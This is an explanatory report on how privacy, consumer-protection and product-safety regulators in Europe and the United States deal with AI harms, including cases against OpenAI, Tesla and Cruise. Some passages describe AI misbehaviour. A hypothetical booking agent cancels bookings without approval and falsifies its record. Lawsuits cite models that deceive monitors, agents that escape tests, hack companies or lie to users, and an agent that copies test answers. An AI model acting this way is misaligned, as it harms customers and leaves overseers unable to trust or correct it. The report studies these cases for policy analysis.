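The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) held that the Garante should have handed over the entire case. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company sets up in the EU before a final decision. The Garante argued that the opinion covered only continuing violations because it described its subject as "mainly" violations of that kind, but the judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". The judge also objected that the Garante's approach would require a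 court to examine the violations themselves just to determine which authority was competent. Other national authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

The court did not examine OpenAI's other nine objections. Its ruling therefore leaves open whether OpenAI broke the law.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the ruling for the European Law Blog, argues that there may now be no authority able to take the case. The Irish authority's power comes from OpenAI's Irish establishment, which did not exist when the company launched ChatGPT. If Ireland cannot punish earlier conduct and Italy no longer can, a company could escape responsibility for its launch by opening an EU office before it is first fined. The EDPB's rule was meant partly to ensure that some authority takes charge, so the court presumably expected Ireland to pick up the case. Ireland's power to do so is untested,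 and the commentary suggests that the question may need to go to the EU's Court of Justice.

When the ruling came out, the Garante said it could not decide whether to appeal until it had seen the court's reasons, which became public in May. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) lists no appeal in its timeline of the case, and there have been no reports of one.

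Spain, Poland, France and several German states also opened inquiries into ChatGPT in 2023. By March 2026 none had published a final decision on the launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Much now depends on Ireland, whose authority is the lead regulator for many of the largest technology companies and has a reputation for being slow. In January 2025 the EU's General Court was still ruling on whether the Irish authority had to investigate a May 2018 complaint about Meta, PPC Land (2026) reports.

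Privacy authorities have also changed companies' practices by means other than fines. The Garante's emergency order led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within weeks, and the annulment did not undo those changes. In 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause, for almost a year, its plans to train AI on users' public posts. It also took X to court, and X agreed to stop using Europeans' posts to train its chatbot. The Cross-Border Data Forum notes that such interventions improve particular practices but set no precedent for other companies. They also mostly concern the data that goes into a model rather than how the model behaves.

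### Replika, DeepSeek and Character.AI

The Garante has had more room to act against companies with no EU establishment. In February 2023, weeks before the ChatGPT order, it told the American company Luka to stop processing the data of Italian users of Replika, an AI companion app. It was worried about children and emotionally vulnerable people. The app had no proper age check, and a child could not validly agree to the contract that seemed to be Luka's legal basis for processing data. In 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million over its legal basis, its privacy notice and the lack of age checks, and opened a second inquiry into how the company trained its model.

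In January 2025 the Garante turned to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Its developers told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. The Garante found their answers wholly inadequate and blocked them from processing Italian users' data. The ban was still in force in March 2026. *Establish, Then Escape?* counts a dozen European authorities investigating DeepSeek in parallel, and warns that all their cases could collapse if the company opened an EU office at the right moment.

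In July 2026 the Garante imposed a €158,000 fine on the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. The Italian news agency Radiocor reported that the Garante had opened the inquiry on its own initiative and found poor privacy notices, a late impact assessment and weak protection for minors. The company had also been late in appointing an EU representative. Only companies without an EU establishment need one, which probably explains why the Garante could still decide the case itself.

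The Garante was concerned about what Replika, an artificial companion, might do to a lonely or very young user, but the violations it could establish were about notices, legal basis and age checks. A company could correct all three and still offer adults a companion that manipulates them.

### False statements about people

Privacy authorities come closest to addressing model deception when they enforce the duty to keep personal data accurate. In 2024 the Austrian campaign group noyb complained on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. OpenAI had said that it could not correct the data, according to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024). The group filed a second complaint after ChatGPT invented a story that a user had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third (noyb, 2025). It asked Norway's privacy authority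 to make OpenAI delete the story and adjust the model.

In the Italian case, OpenAI argued that no language model can be completely accurate and that it warned users about errors. An EDPB task force had already considered this argument. It accepted that training is not necessarily meant to provide accurate information, but noted that people are likely to believe the answers anyway. It concluded that companies should warn users, but that warnings do not release them from the duty of accuracy. European authorities have yet to issue a decision against OpenAI that settles how accurate a chatbot has to be.

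Both complaints ended up in Ireland, like the Garante's accuracy charge. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had passed the birthday complaint to a complaint-handling unit by January 2025, as noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records, and it had taken over the Norwegian one by June. Complaints can also end without a finding. The commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) concerns a Dutch complaint about OpenAI that the complainant withdrew after a settlement. In Canada, by contrast, four privacy regulators published a 128-page report on ChatGPT in May 2026. They concluded that OpenAI had broken federal and provincial privacy laws, and accuracy was one of the seven issues they covered, according to PPC Land's *Canadian regulators find ChatGPT privacy rules broken from the start* (2026).

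These cases count partly against the prediction that privacy authorities will focus on leaks and pay little attention to a model's outputs. The Garante raised the issue of false outputs within ten days of the leak, and it gave up the charge because of the one-stop shop, not for lack of interest.

However, the accuracy duty applies whatever the cause of a falsehood. An authority has to establish that a statement about a person is untrue, but not whether the model made a random error or produced the falsehood to get a task done. The second question matters more for AI safety. The duty also covers only statements about people. If the hotel-booking agent falsely wrote that a named supervisor had approved a cancellation, the entry would be false personal data about that supervisor, but the duty would not apply if the agent falsely reported that it had tested a backup system.

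### AI agents and data protection by design

Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, explain how privacy law can apply to loss of control, even though the two seem a poor fit. A controller decides why and how to process personal data. If it lets an AI agent choose how to do a task, that is itself a decision about how to process the data, so the controller is responsible for what the agent does and cannot plead that the agent acted alone.

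Data protection by design adds a duty that applies before anything goes wrong. Reed and colleagues argue that the controller has to restrict an agent by technical means, so that it cannot process data in ways the controller did not intend, and that a policy for reviewing the agent's decisions is not enough. The travel company had only told its booking agent not to open other guests' records. On this reading, the company broke the law when it gave the agent access to every guest's records, regardless of how the agent then behaved. The security duty would also cover the cancellations, because the agent changed guests' records without permission.

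This would be useful regulation because a technical limit on access works whether or not anyone understands the model's behaviour, and an authority could demand one without waiting for an injury. However, there is little precedent for it. Reed and colleagues cite a British case against Snap, about a chatbot's risk assessment, and a German case against the retailer H&M, about the build-up of information on employees' health and beliefs. Neither involved an agent that had exceeded its instructions.

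The design duty also does little to help an authority discover problems. A company that poorly restricts its agents' access will not report itself, and customers cannot see what an agent has access to. An authority can ask for a company's impact assessment, as the Garante did with OpenAI, but it first needs a reason to ask. Companies may also prefer not to monitor their agents closely because, as Reed and colleagues point out, doing so produces evidence that a regulator can use against them.

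Even after an incident, an investigator may struggle to learn much from it. An agent's account of its own reasoning may be plausible but untrue, and one failure is weak evidence of whether the same system will fail that way again. The design duty also falls mainly on the company using the agent, which may not know about weaknesses that the model's developer has found. Reed and colleagues therefore want regulation to cover the whole supply chain.

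Privacy law applies only where personal data is involved. A developer would not have to tell a privacy authority that its model can write software for attacking power stations, or that an agent had broken out of a test and copied the answers. If the agent then broke into another company and read its customer records, that company would have to send a breach notice. The notice would describe the company's own security, and the people writing it might not know that the intruder was an AI.

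Data protection law also covers some kinds of misuse better than others. A fake sexual image of a real person involves that person's data, and the Irish Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry into such images made with X's chatbot, Grok. When a criminal uses a model to write fraudulent emails, the criminal decides how to use the victims' data, so the developer would probably bear little responsibility under the GDPR, even if its model had readily helped.

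## Consumer-protection agencies

Consumer law covers almost anything a business sells, whether or not it uses personal data. In the United States, the FTC enforces a federal ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws.

### The case for consumer agencies

Most of these laws are decades older than today's AI, and their supporters see that as an advantage. When the FTC announced five AI cases in September 2024, its chair, Lina Khan, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books", as The Washington Times (2024) reported. An agency that enforces a general law can act against a new product as soon as it goes on sale, without waiting for a legislature to define it.

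State attorneys general prepared to apply their existing laws to AI products. In February 2025, their national association published an analysis of how those laws apply. According to The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, the analysis named consumer protection statutes among the main tools.

Kris Kobach, the attorney general of Kansas, sued OpenAI in October 2026 and said it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress. He said that members of Congress had submitted more than 150 bills, most of which had not reached a committee vote, and that the product was already harming people. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) also quotes two other attorneys general on their duty to victims. Brenna Bird said that Iowa law lets the attorney general act for all the Iowans a company has hurt. Mike Hilgers wanted Nebraska parents on the jury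 that would decide what harm Nebraska had suffered.

Victims give a consumer agency a clear reason to act and evidence that a jury can follow, so the agency has a weak case against a dangerous system that has not yet hurt anyone.

### Deception and unfairness

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

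1. It is likely to mislead consumers. The FTC need not show that the company meant to mislead anyone, or that anyone actually fell for it.
2. A reasonable consumer could take it that way. If a company aims its message at a particular group, such as children, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers buy or how they use a product.

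Congress wrote the test for unfairness into the FTC Act in 1994. It also has three parts, and none of them requires a false statement:

1. The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. Lost money and risks to health or safety count, and so can a small loss to a large number of people. Distress on its own usually does not.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
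3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

State laws vary, but many follow these federal tests.

The travel company's promise of human approval was false, customers had every reason to believe it, and it would matter to anyone booking a holiday with the company. Unfairness would be harder to prove than deception. The guests could not have foreseen the cancellations, but a court might not consider eleven lost rooms a substantial injury, and the company would point to the benefits of cheap service at all hours. An agency that can use both tests will usually start with deception, based on the false promise on the website.

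### DoNotPay and the 2024 sweep

The FTC called its five cases of September 2024 Operation AI Comply. The clearest example is the case against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to an "AI lawyer". The company said its service could "generate perfectly valid legal documents in no time" and replace a human lawyer. It also told small businesses that it could check their websites for legal violations, according to the FTC's *Operation AI Comply* (2024).

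The FTC's evidence mostly concerned what DoNotPay had failed to do. According to a summary of the complaint by ML Strategies, a Washington consulting firm, DoNotPay employed no attorneys and had never tested its chatbot's work against a human lawyer's. DoNotPay settled, agreeing to pay $193,000, stop making the misleading claims and tell certain past subscribers about the case.

Under American advertising law, a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before it makes one. DoNotPay had none, so the FTC did not have to prove that any particular document was wrong. An agency with few AI specialists can win a case like this. The rule also gives companies a reason to test their systems, but only for the abilities they advertise. DoNotPay could have met its legal duty by running the tests or by dropping the comparison with lawyers.

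Three of the other companies, Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine, promised customers easy income from online businesses and used AI largely as a sales pitch. The fifth, Rytr, sold a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. Bloomberg Law's *FTC’s AI Crackdown Pushes Boundaries of Its Oversight Power* (2024) noted that the sweep raised questions about how far the agency could extend its powers.

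None of the five cases concerned a system that had escaped its operator's control. This fits the prediction that consumer agencies will concentrate on false claims that cost customers money, but it is weak evidence because few companies were selling AI agents in 2024, so the FTC had few loss-of-control cases to find.

### The inquiry into companion chatbots

The FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a study, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. On 11 September 2025 it used this power on seven companies whose chatbots can act as friends or companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*).

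The questions went well beyond advertising. According to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots*, the FTC asked how the companies made money from users' engagement, approved characters, and tested for harm before and after release. It also asked how they enforced age limits and what they did with personal information from conversations. An agency could learn from the answers about a problem that no customer has noticed.

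The FTC used an unusually probing tool, but the problem it was investigating was already a public scandal. Seventeen days before the inquiry began, a coalition of 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about sexual conversations between chatbots and children. Their letter drew on internal Meta documents that allowed the company's AI assistant to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children", according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025).

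More than a year later, the FTC does not appear to have published any findings. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) had expected the inquiry to lay the groundwork for new policy or enforcement, and the FTC may still be using the answers in nonpublic investigations. Studies of this kind are slow. The FTC sent its questions to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024, and companies could release and replace several generations of chatbots in that time.

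The inquiry's focus on children also left gaps. In February 2026, two senators raised the risks to older people, citing the effects of ageing on memory and judgement (Scott and Gillibrand, 2026, *Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots*).

### Eight states against OpenAI

The states moved faster. Kentucky sued Character Technologies over Character.AI in early 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls this the first state action against an AI chatbot. Florida sued OpenAI in June. Its complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's policy on parental controls, then describes tragedies in which ChatGPT allegedly played a part, according to the Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026).

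On 14 October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They say ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, fed users' delusions and coached people, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. All the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) compares the suits with a case in New Mexico, where Meta had said its platforms were safe for children. A jury and a judge there ordered Meta to pay a total of $942 million.

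The states argue mostly by comparing OpenAI's statements with ChatGPT's behaviour. *Defective Products* (Kampmark, 2026), a commentary hostile to the AI industry, quotes the complaints at length. The states object to the app's "13+" age rating, the description "safe by default", assurances that ChatGPT limits its answers to risky requests, and claims that it can carry out complicated tasks without human oversight. Iowa also alleges that OpenAI failed to give proper warnings.

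OpenAI replies that it has built protections for young people that many competitors lack. The Associated Press points out in *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) that the states' allegations may all concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states doubt that the current version is any safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections did not work as intended. OpenAI will probably also argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers as speech, and that the people who came to harm were already in crisis before they used it. The states have not yet proved their claims in court.

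If they succeed, the payments could far exceed DoNotPay's $193,000. Arkansas wants $10,000 for each violation (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). If a court counted 100,000 violations, Arkansas alone could collect $1 billion.

The states also want orders that would apply to OpenAI's research. They have asked for verified testing of models and quick disclosure whenever an agent escapes from a test. Arkansas wants OpenAI to stop testing advanced models until independent monitors confirm that the tests are safe. The states have also asked courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves, unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. That last order would be hard to enforce because "aligned with human values" is so vague. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory,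 because it required "reasonable" data security, a less vague standard, without saying what that meant. Arkansas's request is more practical, since the monitors would supply technical knowledge that an attorney general's office is unlikely to have.

### The incentive to promise less

A company accused of deception has a gap between what it says and what it does. It can close the gap by making the product safer or by promising less, and promising less is usually cheaper. The booking agent shows what happens if the travel company changes only its website:

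| What customers read before booking | Case for deception | Case for unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| "A person approves every change" | Strong | Possible, if the injury is substantial |
| Nothing about who approves changes | Weak, unless the website implies human checks elsewhere | Possible, if the injury is substantial, because guests had no warning |
| A clear warning that an AI agent may cancel bookings without approval | Almost none | Weaker, because guests could have booked elsewhere |

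The agent is equally dangerous in all three rows. An honest warning removes the deception and weakens the case for unfairness, because it helps customers avoid the injury.

The warning still does some good, because customers who dislike it can book elsewhere, which gives the company a commercial reason to fix its agent. But this works only if customers have a safer alternative. If every leading model sometimes ignores instructions, accurate warnings from each developer do little to help buyers choose. The warning also does nothing for people who never see it, such as the owners of a computer system that someone else's agent breaks into.

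Defenders of consumer law can answer that it also covers omissions, so a company cannot escape liability by keeping quiet about a danger it knows of. Florida, for example, accuses OpenAI of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to its Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

An FTC precedent limits this answer. In a 1984 case about International Harvester tractors, which could spray hot fuel when a farmer loosened the fuel cap, the FTC found that the company had not adequately warned farmers. It held that this silence was not deceptive, because nothing the company had said made it misleading. An omission is easiest to challenge when it turns another statement into a half-truth. This is a small obstacle today because AI companies talk so much about safety, but it would grow if they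 said less.

The FTC still found against International Harvester, because it judged the company's failure to warn *unfair*. Unfairness is the better answer to the whole objection, particularly when the victims are not customers. If an AI agent attacks a company's server, that company could not have avoided the injury by reading the developer's terms of service.

An agency that relies on unfairness must still show that injury has happened or is likely, which is difficult after a near miss. It must also weigh a rare but severe risk against the everyday benefits of a widely used product, and a judge may not accept its estimate of either. Campaign groups have begun to test how far unfairness law goes. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other groups joined, uses a California statute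 against five AI developers over cyberattacks by their agents and similar events.

Consumer law can reach a dangerous AI system even when its maker describes it accurately, but agencies have so far preferred cases that involve a false claim. This choice of cases distorts which risks get noticed more than the limits of the agencies' powers do. It is unclear whether companies have responded by promising less. They have strong reasons to keep advertising safety, since schools, employers and parents want it. A law requiring companies to publish their safety plans would also prevent them from saying nothing about safety.

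A more immediate danger is that companies will disclose less about their failures. *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the attorneys general relied partly on OpenAI's own admissions that advanced models had gone rogue and that agents had hacked into companies and arranged ways to lie to users. As under privacy law, a company can leave less evidence for its opponents by looking for fewer problems, and also by publishing less about those it finds. Florida's charge of concealment counters the incentive to publish less by making it risky to hide a known danger, but it does not deter companies from failing to look for dangers.

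### Model deception, loss of control and misuse

Consumer agencies can act on some false statements by models without determining why the model made them, as privacy authorities can when they enforce the duty of accuracy. If a chatbot gives a customer false medical advice, the agency can compare that advice with what the company said about its product.

The October suits come closer to model deception when they describe ChatGPT's manner. Arizona alleges in its complaint that OpenAI designed it "to be overly agreeable and to feign human compassion". AI researchers call the first habit sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The states treat it as a design choice OpenAI made to win trust and collect data, which makes the company responsible and gives a court something specific to order. This account fits less well if sycophancy is an unintended result of training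 that the developer has tried and failed to remove.

A model that deceives its developer does not mislead consumers, so a consumer-protection agency needs another basis for acting. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state's November 2026 suit cites models that "attempt to deceive monitors" as evidence against OpenAI's promises about safety.

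Attorneys general have taken more interest in loss of control than their usual work would suggest. In August 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, 15 of them told OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to it until the company could show it would run them responsibly (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The October suits covered both "cyberhacking agents" and harm to children, and the FTC sent subpoenas over safety incidents the same month. A consumer agency can therefore move beyond advertising quickly when an incident is serious enough.

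But the break-in had an identifiable victim and was international news. If an agent escaped from a test and did no visible damage, no consumer would complain, and people outside the company might never hear of it. Even for harm to children, the states relied heavily on what other people had discovered. Iowa's petition, for example, cites lawsuits by parents whose children had died.

When a fraudster uses AI to cheat people, a consumer-protection agency can pursue the fraudster under ordinary law. Pursuing the company that supplied the tool is harder, but there is a precedent outside AI. Neovi ran a website where people could create cheques, but it did not properly verify that they controlled the bank accounts. Fraudsters used it to draw on strangers' accounts, and in 2010 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that Neovi's own conduct was unfair, whether or not the victims were its customers.

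An agency could use the same reasoning against an AI developer that ignored obvious and widespread abuse. Its case would be weaker against the developer of a general-purpose model that millions of people use lawfully, because those benefits count in the developer's favour. The FTC's case against Rytr over fake reviews raised this difficulty, and the agency later withdrew its order. The states suing OpenAI, which allege that ChatGPT helped people plan mass shootings, have an easier argument because they can point to the company's assurances that it limits dangerous requests. Their case would be harder if OpenAI had released the same model with no limits and told the public so.

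## Product-safety regulators

A product-safety regulator can act against a dangerous product whatever its maker has said about it. The regulator asks whether the product is safe enough to be on the market, so a company cannot lower the standard by promising less. The EU modelled much of the AI Act on its safety rules for goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices.

### The case for product-safety regulators

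Privacy and consumer agencies usually act after something has gone wrong. Before the first sale, product law requires manufacturers to look for hazards, test the product and keep records that an inspector can demand later. This approach suits AI because developers know far more about their systems than any official does.

If a danger appears anyway, the regulator can order a recall. A recall protects everyone who owns the product, including people who never noticed a problem.

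### The EU method

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants shows how the method works, because the AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. Once the rules apply, there will be six steps:

1. The company states the system's *intended purpose* in its instructions, contracts and marketing. The purpose largely decides which rules apply.
2. It runs a risk-management process for as long as the system is on the market. It looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as software that marks down women, and reduces them through better design or clearer instructions.
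3. It carries out a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking that also appears on toys and kettles, and registers the system in an EU database.
5. A market surveillance authority can inspect the system. It can demand documents and data, visit without warning and, under certain conditions, read the source code.
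6. If the system presents a risk and breaks the rules, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers products that customers already have.

Companies do much of the checking themselves. The European Commission's *Article 43* page explains that a provider of recruitment software assesses its own system without an outside body. Providers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, need an independent assessor unless they have fully applied official standards. AI in a medical device or a lift goes through the existing procedure for that product.

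The deadlines at the last step are short. Under the procedure described on the European Commission's *Article 79* page, a company has at most 15 working days to comply with an order. If it doesn't, the authority can ban the system in its own country. The ban counts as justified across the EU unless another country's authority or the Commission objects within three months.

The first step, classifying a use of AI by risk, can be difficult. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites a study in which experts could not settle the risk category of nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. Draft guidelines from May 2026 would stop companies from avoiding the high-risk rules with a mere disclaimer when high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. But the 2026 amendments to the Act gave companies' own descriptions more weight. Under them, AI that a provider intends only for convenience,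 automation or better performance does not serve a "safety function", even inside a regulated product.

The same amendments, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), set new dates for the high-risk rules:

| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices, lifts and toys | 2 August 2028 |
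| AI in machinery, through new requirements in the machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

Other high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The EU said it delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards and the national bodies that would apply them were late. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The EU therefore has a detailed method for high-risk AI but has not yet enforced it.

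### The American crash-reporting order

Car regulation has a much longer record. In the United States, a manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet federal standards and can then sell them without government approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates afterwards and can order a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety.

Before 2021 NHTSA had few timely reports of crashes involving automation, and their quality varied between manufacturers. It then issued a standing order that makes named companies report them. The order covers "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road, and automated driving systems, which do all the driving within set conditions. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the current duties, which apply if the system was in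 use during the crash or the 30 seconds before it:

| Event | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an air-bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 or in a crash where the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Report the following month |
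| A near miss | No report | No report |

Under NHTSA's crash-reporting order, a company must report an alleged crash before it has checked the facts, even if the allegation comes from a newspaper or a lawsuit. The company doesn't have to decide whether the software caused the crash. In May 2026 the order covered 106 companies, and NHTSA expected about 9,600 reports and updates a year.

The crash reports that companies file with NHTSA are a poor guide to which cars are safest. Many cars with driver assistance send little data to their manufacturer, which may hear of a crash only if the owner gets in touch. A company with excellent data might report all 50 of its crashes, while a rival with 100 crashes and poor data reports 20. Companies also do not have to say how many miles their cars have driven. For these reasons, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns readers not to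 treat the reports as representative of all crashes.

According to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, some people expected the Trump administration to repeal the order in 2025, but NHTSA eased the order's requirements instead. In 2026 the agency declined to add near misses because that would increase the burden on industry. It estimated the order's burden at 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319.

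### Tesla's Autopilot

In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation into Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, covering about 765,000 cars. The agency had identified 11 crashes since 2018 in which Teslas using Autopilot or its cruise control hit something at the scene of an earlier accident where emergency vehicles were present.

NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot grew to cover 956 crashes. In more than half of those with detailed enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before the impact. The agency concluded that Autopilot let drivers stop paying attention too easily. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

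Tesla disagreed with this analysis but recalled just over two million cars in December 2023, almost all it had sold in the United States. It updated the cars' software remotely to make warnings more prominent and checks on drivers' attention stricter.

Four months later NHTSA closed the original investigation and opened another into whether the update worked. By May 2024 it knew of 20 crashes in cars that had received the update. Some of the changes required the owner to opt in, and a driver could easily reverse them. A software recall can reach millions of cars within days, but a high completion rate is weak evidence that drivers are safer.

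The case shows that a product regulator can consider more than faulty parts. NHTSA treated the way people used Autopilot as part of the product's safety, and it noted that the name might lead drivers to expect too much of the system. It had less interest in the advertising, and in 2026 it told a member of the public that marketing was outside the scope of the crash-reporting order. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can act against misleading car advertisements, brought a separate case over the name.

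### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's staff knew about the dragging when they met officials the next day. They played a video of the crash but did not mention what happened after the car first stopped. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA under the crash-reporting order also left out the dragging.

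California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the department the full video. On 24 October the department suspended the company's driverless permits, and in November Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

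Mandatory reports depend on the honesty of the company that writes them. But the order forced Cruise to make a formal statement about the crash, so NHTSA could punish the company for what it left out. Cruise deceived the regulator, but the car's cameras had recorded the dragging accurately. If the car had falsified its record, as the hotel-booking agent did, Cruise might have sent the same incomplete report in good faith.

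### Investigations without a crash

NHTSA's more recent cases include some in which a car broke the rules of the road without hitting anyone. In October 2025 it opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas with "Full Self-Driving", a more capable system that still requires a human driver to supervise it. According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025), NHTSA was reviewing 58 reports of behaviour such as running red lights and turning into oncoming lanes, which involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries. It also planned to examine how the cars behaved at railway crossings, after senators pointed to a growing number of near-collisions there. A year earlier it had begun investigating 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in poor visibility.

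Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because some had driven past stopped school buses, although no child had been hurt.

NHTSA moved even earlier with the Cybercab, a Tesla robotaxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It opened an audit on 3 September 2026, the day the car went into commercial service. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit examines how Tesla certified the car, including how far the company relied on the view that some federal standards do not apply to the car. The audit might reveal a dangerous omission before anyone is injured, but a properly certified car can still drive badly.

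In October the agency also began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The petitioner sent links to three videos, and NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries. The evaluation is weaker evidence of the agency's priorities, because the law requires the agency to consider such petitions and it has not yet decided whether to investigate.

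These cases count against the prediction that product-safety regulators will neglect near misses. The Waymo recall is the clearest example because it was based on dangerous driving alone. But the driving happened on public roads, where witnesses could film it and anyone could recognise the danger. People outside a company are much less likely to see an AI agent exceed its permissions.

Serious crashes have continued. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026), Hill and Parkinson drew on NHTSA's filings and questioned how much the public can learn from the redacted records. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, the description of the crash and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Outsiders need all three to tell whether an update has fixed an old fault.

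### Medical software that changes

Regular software updates may also make a safety check outdated. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, and a significant change can require a new review. If developers had to wait for a review each time they retrained a model, they might leave a worse version in use.

Congress addressed this in 2022 by letting the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they could bring. The maker of software that detects lung tumours, for example, might get permission to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided the software still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans. The maker could not use the same plan to have the software start diagnosing broken ribs.

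The AI Act has a similar exception. A high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment if it changes substantially or is given a new intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, a system that keeps learning does not need one if the provider planned the changes and had them assessed at the start. Novelli and colleagues see advantages in change plans like those in medicine, but point out that a plan cannot cover spontaneous changes by developers or the organisations using the system.

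### When the product is an agent

An agent's behaviour can change without any update to its software. Suppose the travel company gives its booking agent a credit card and lets it pay refunds. The model is the same and the agent still serves hotel customers, but it can now lose the company far more money.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act handles AI agents badly because it regulates "artifacts", meaning particular models and systems. The Act assumes that a provider can define a system before release and that its risks will then stay fairly stable. But an agent's risks depend on the tools it can use, the permissions it has and the other systems it interacts with, and its provider may control none of these.

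The paper describes the problem in several of the Act's requirements. Accuracy is hard to assess when a task has no single right answer, such as allocating scarce housing assistance. The Act's robustness requirement mostly covers technical faults, with remedies such as backup systems, but an agent can work without a fault and still pursue its goal in a way nobody wanted. Human oversight, including a "stop" button, helps only if someone can understand what the agent is doing in time to intervene, and stopping the agent may not undo what it has already done.

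The Act also divides responsibility unevenly. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it, while the organisation using it chooses the system's tools and permissions. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, that organisation must monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it, but the Act does not clearly require it to implement the provider's other oversight measures.

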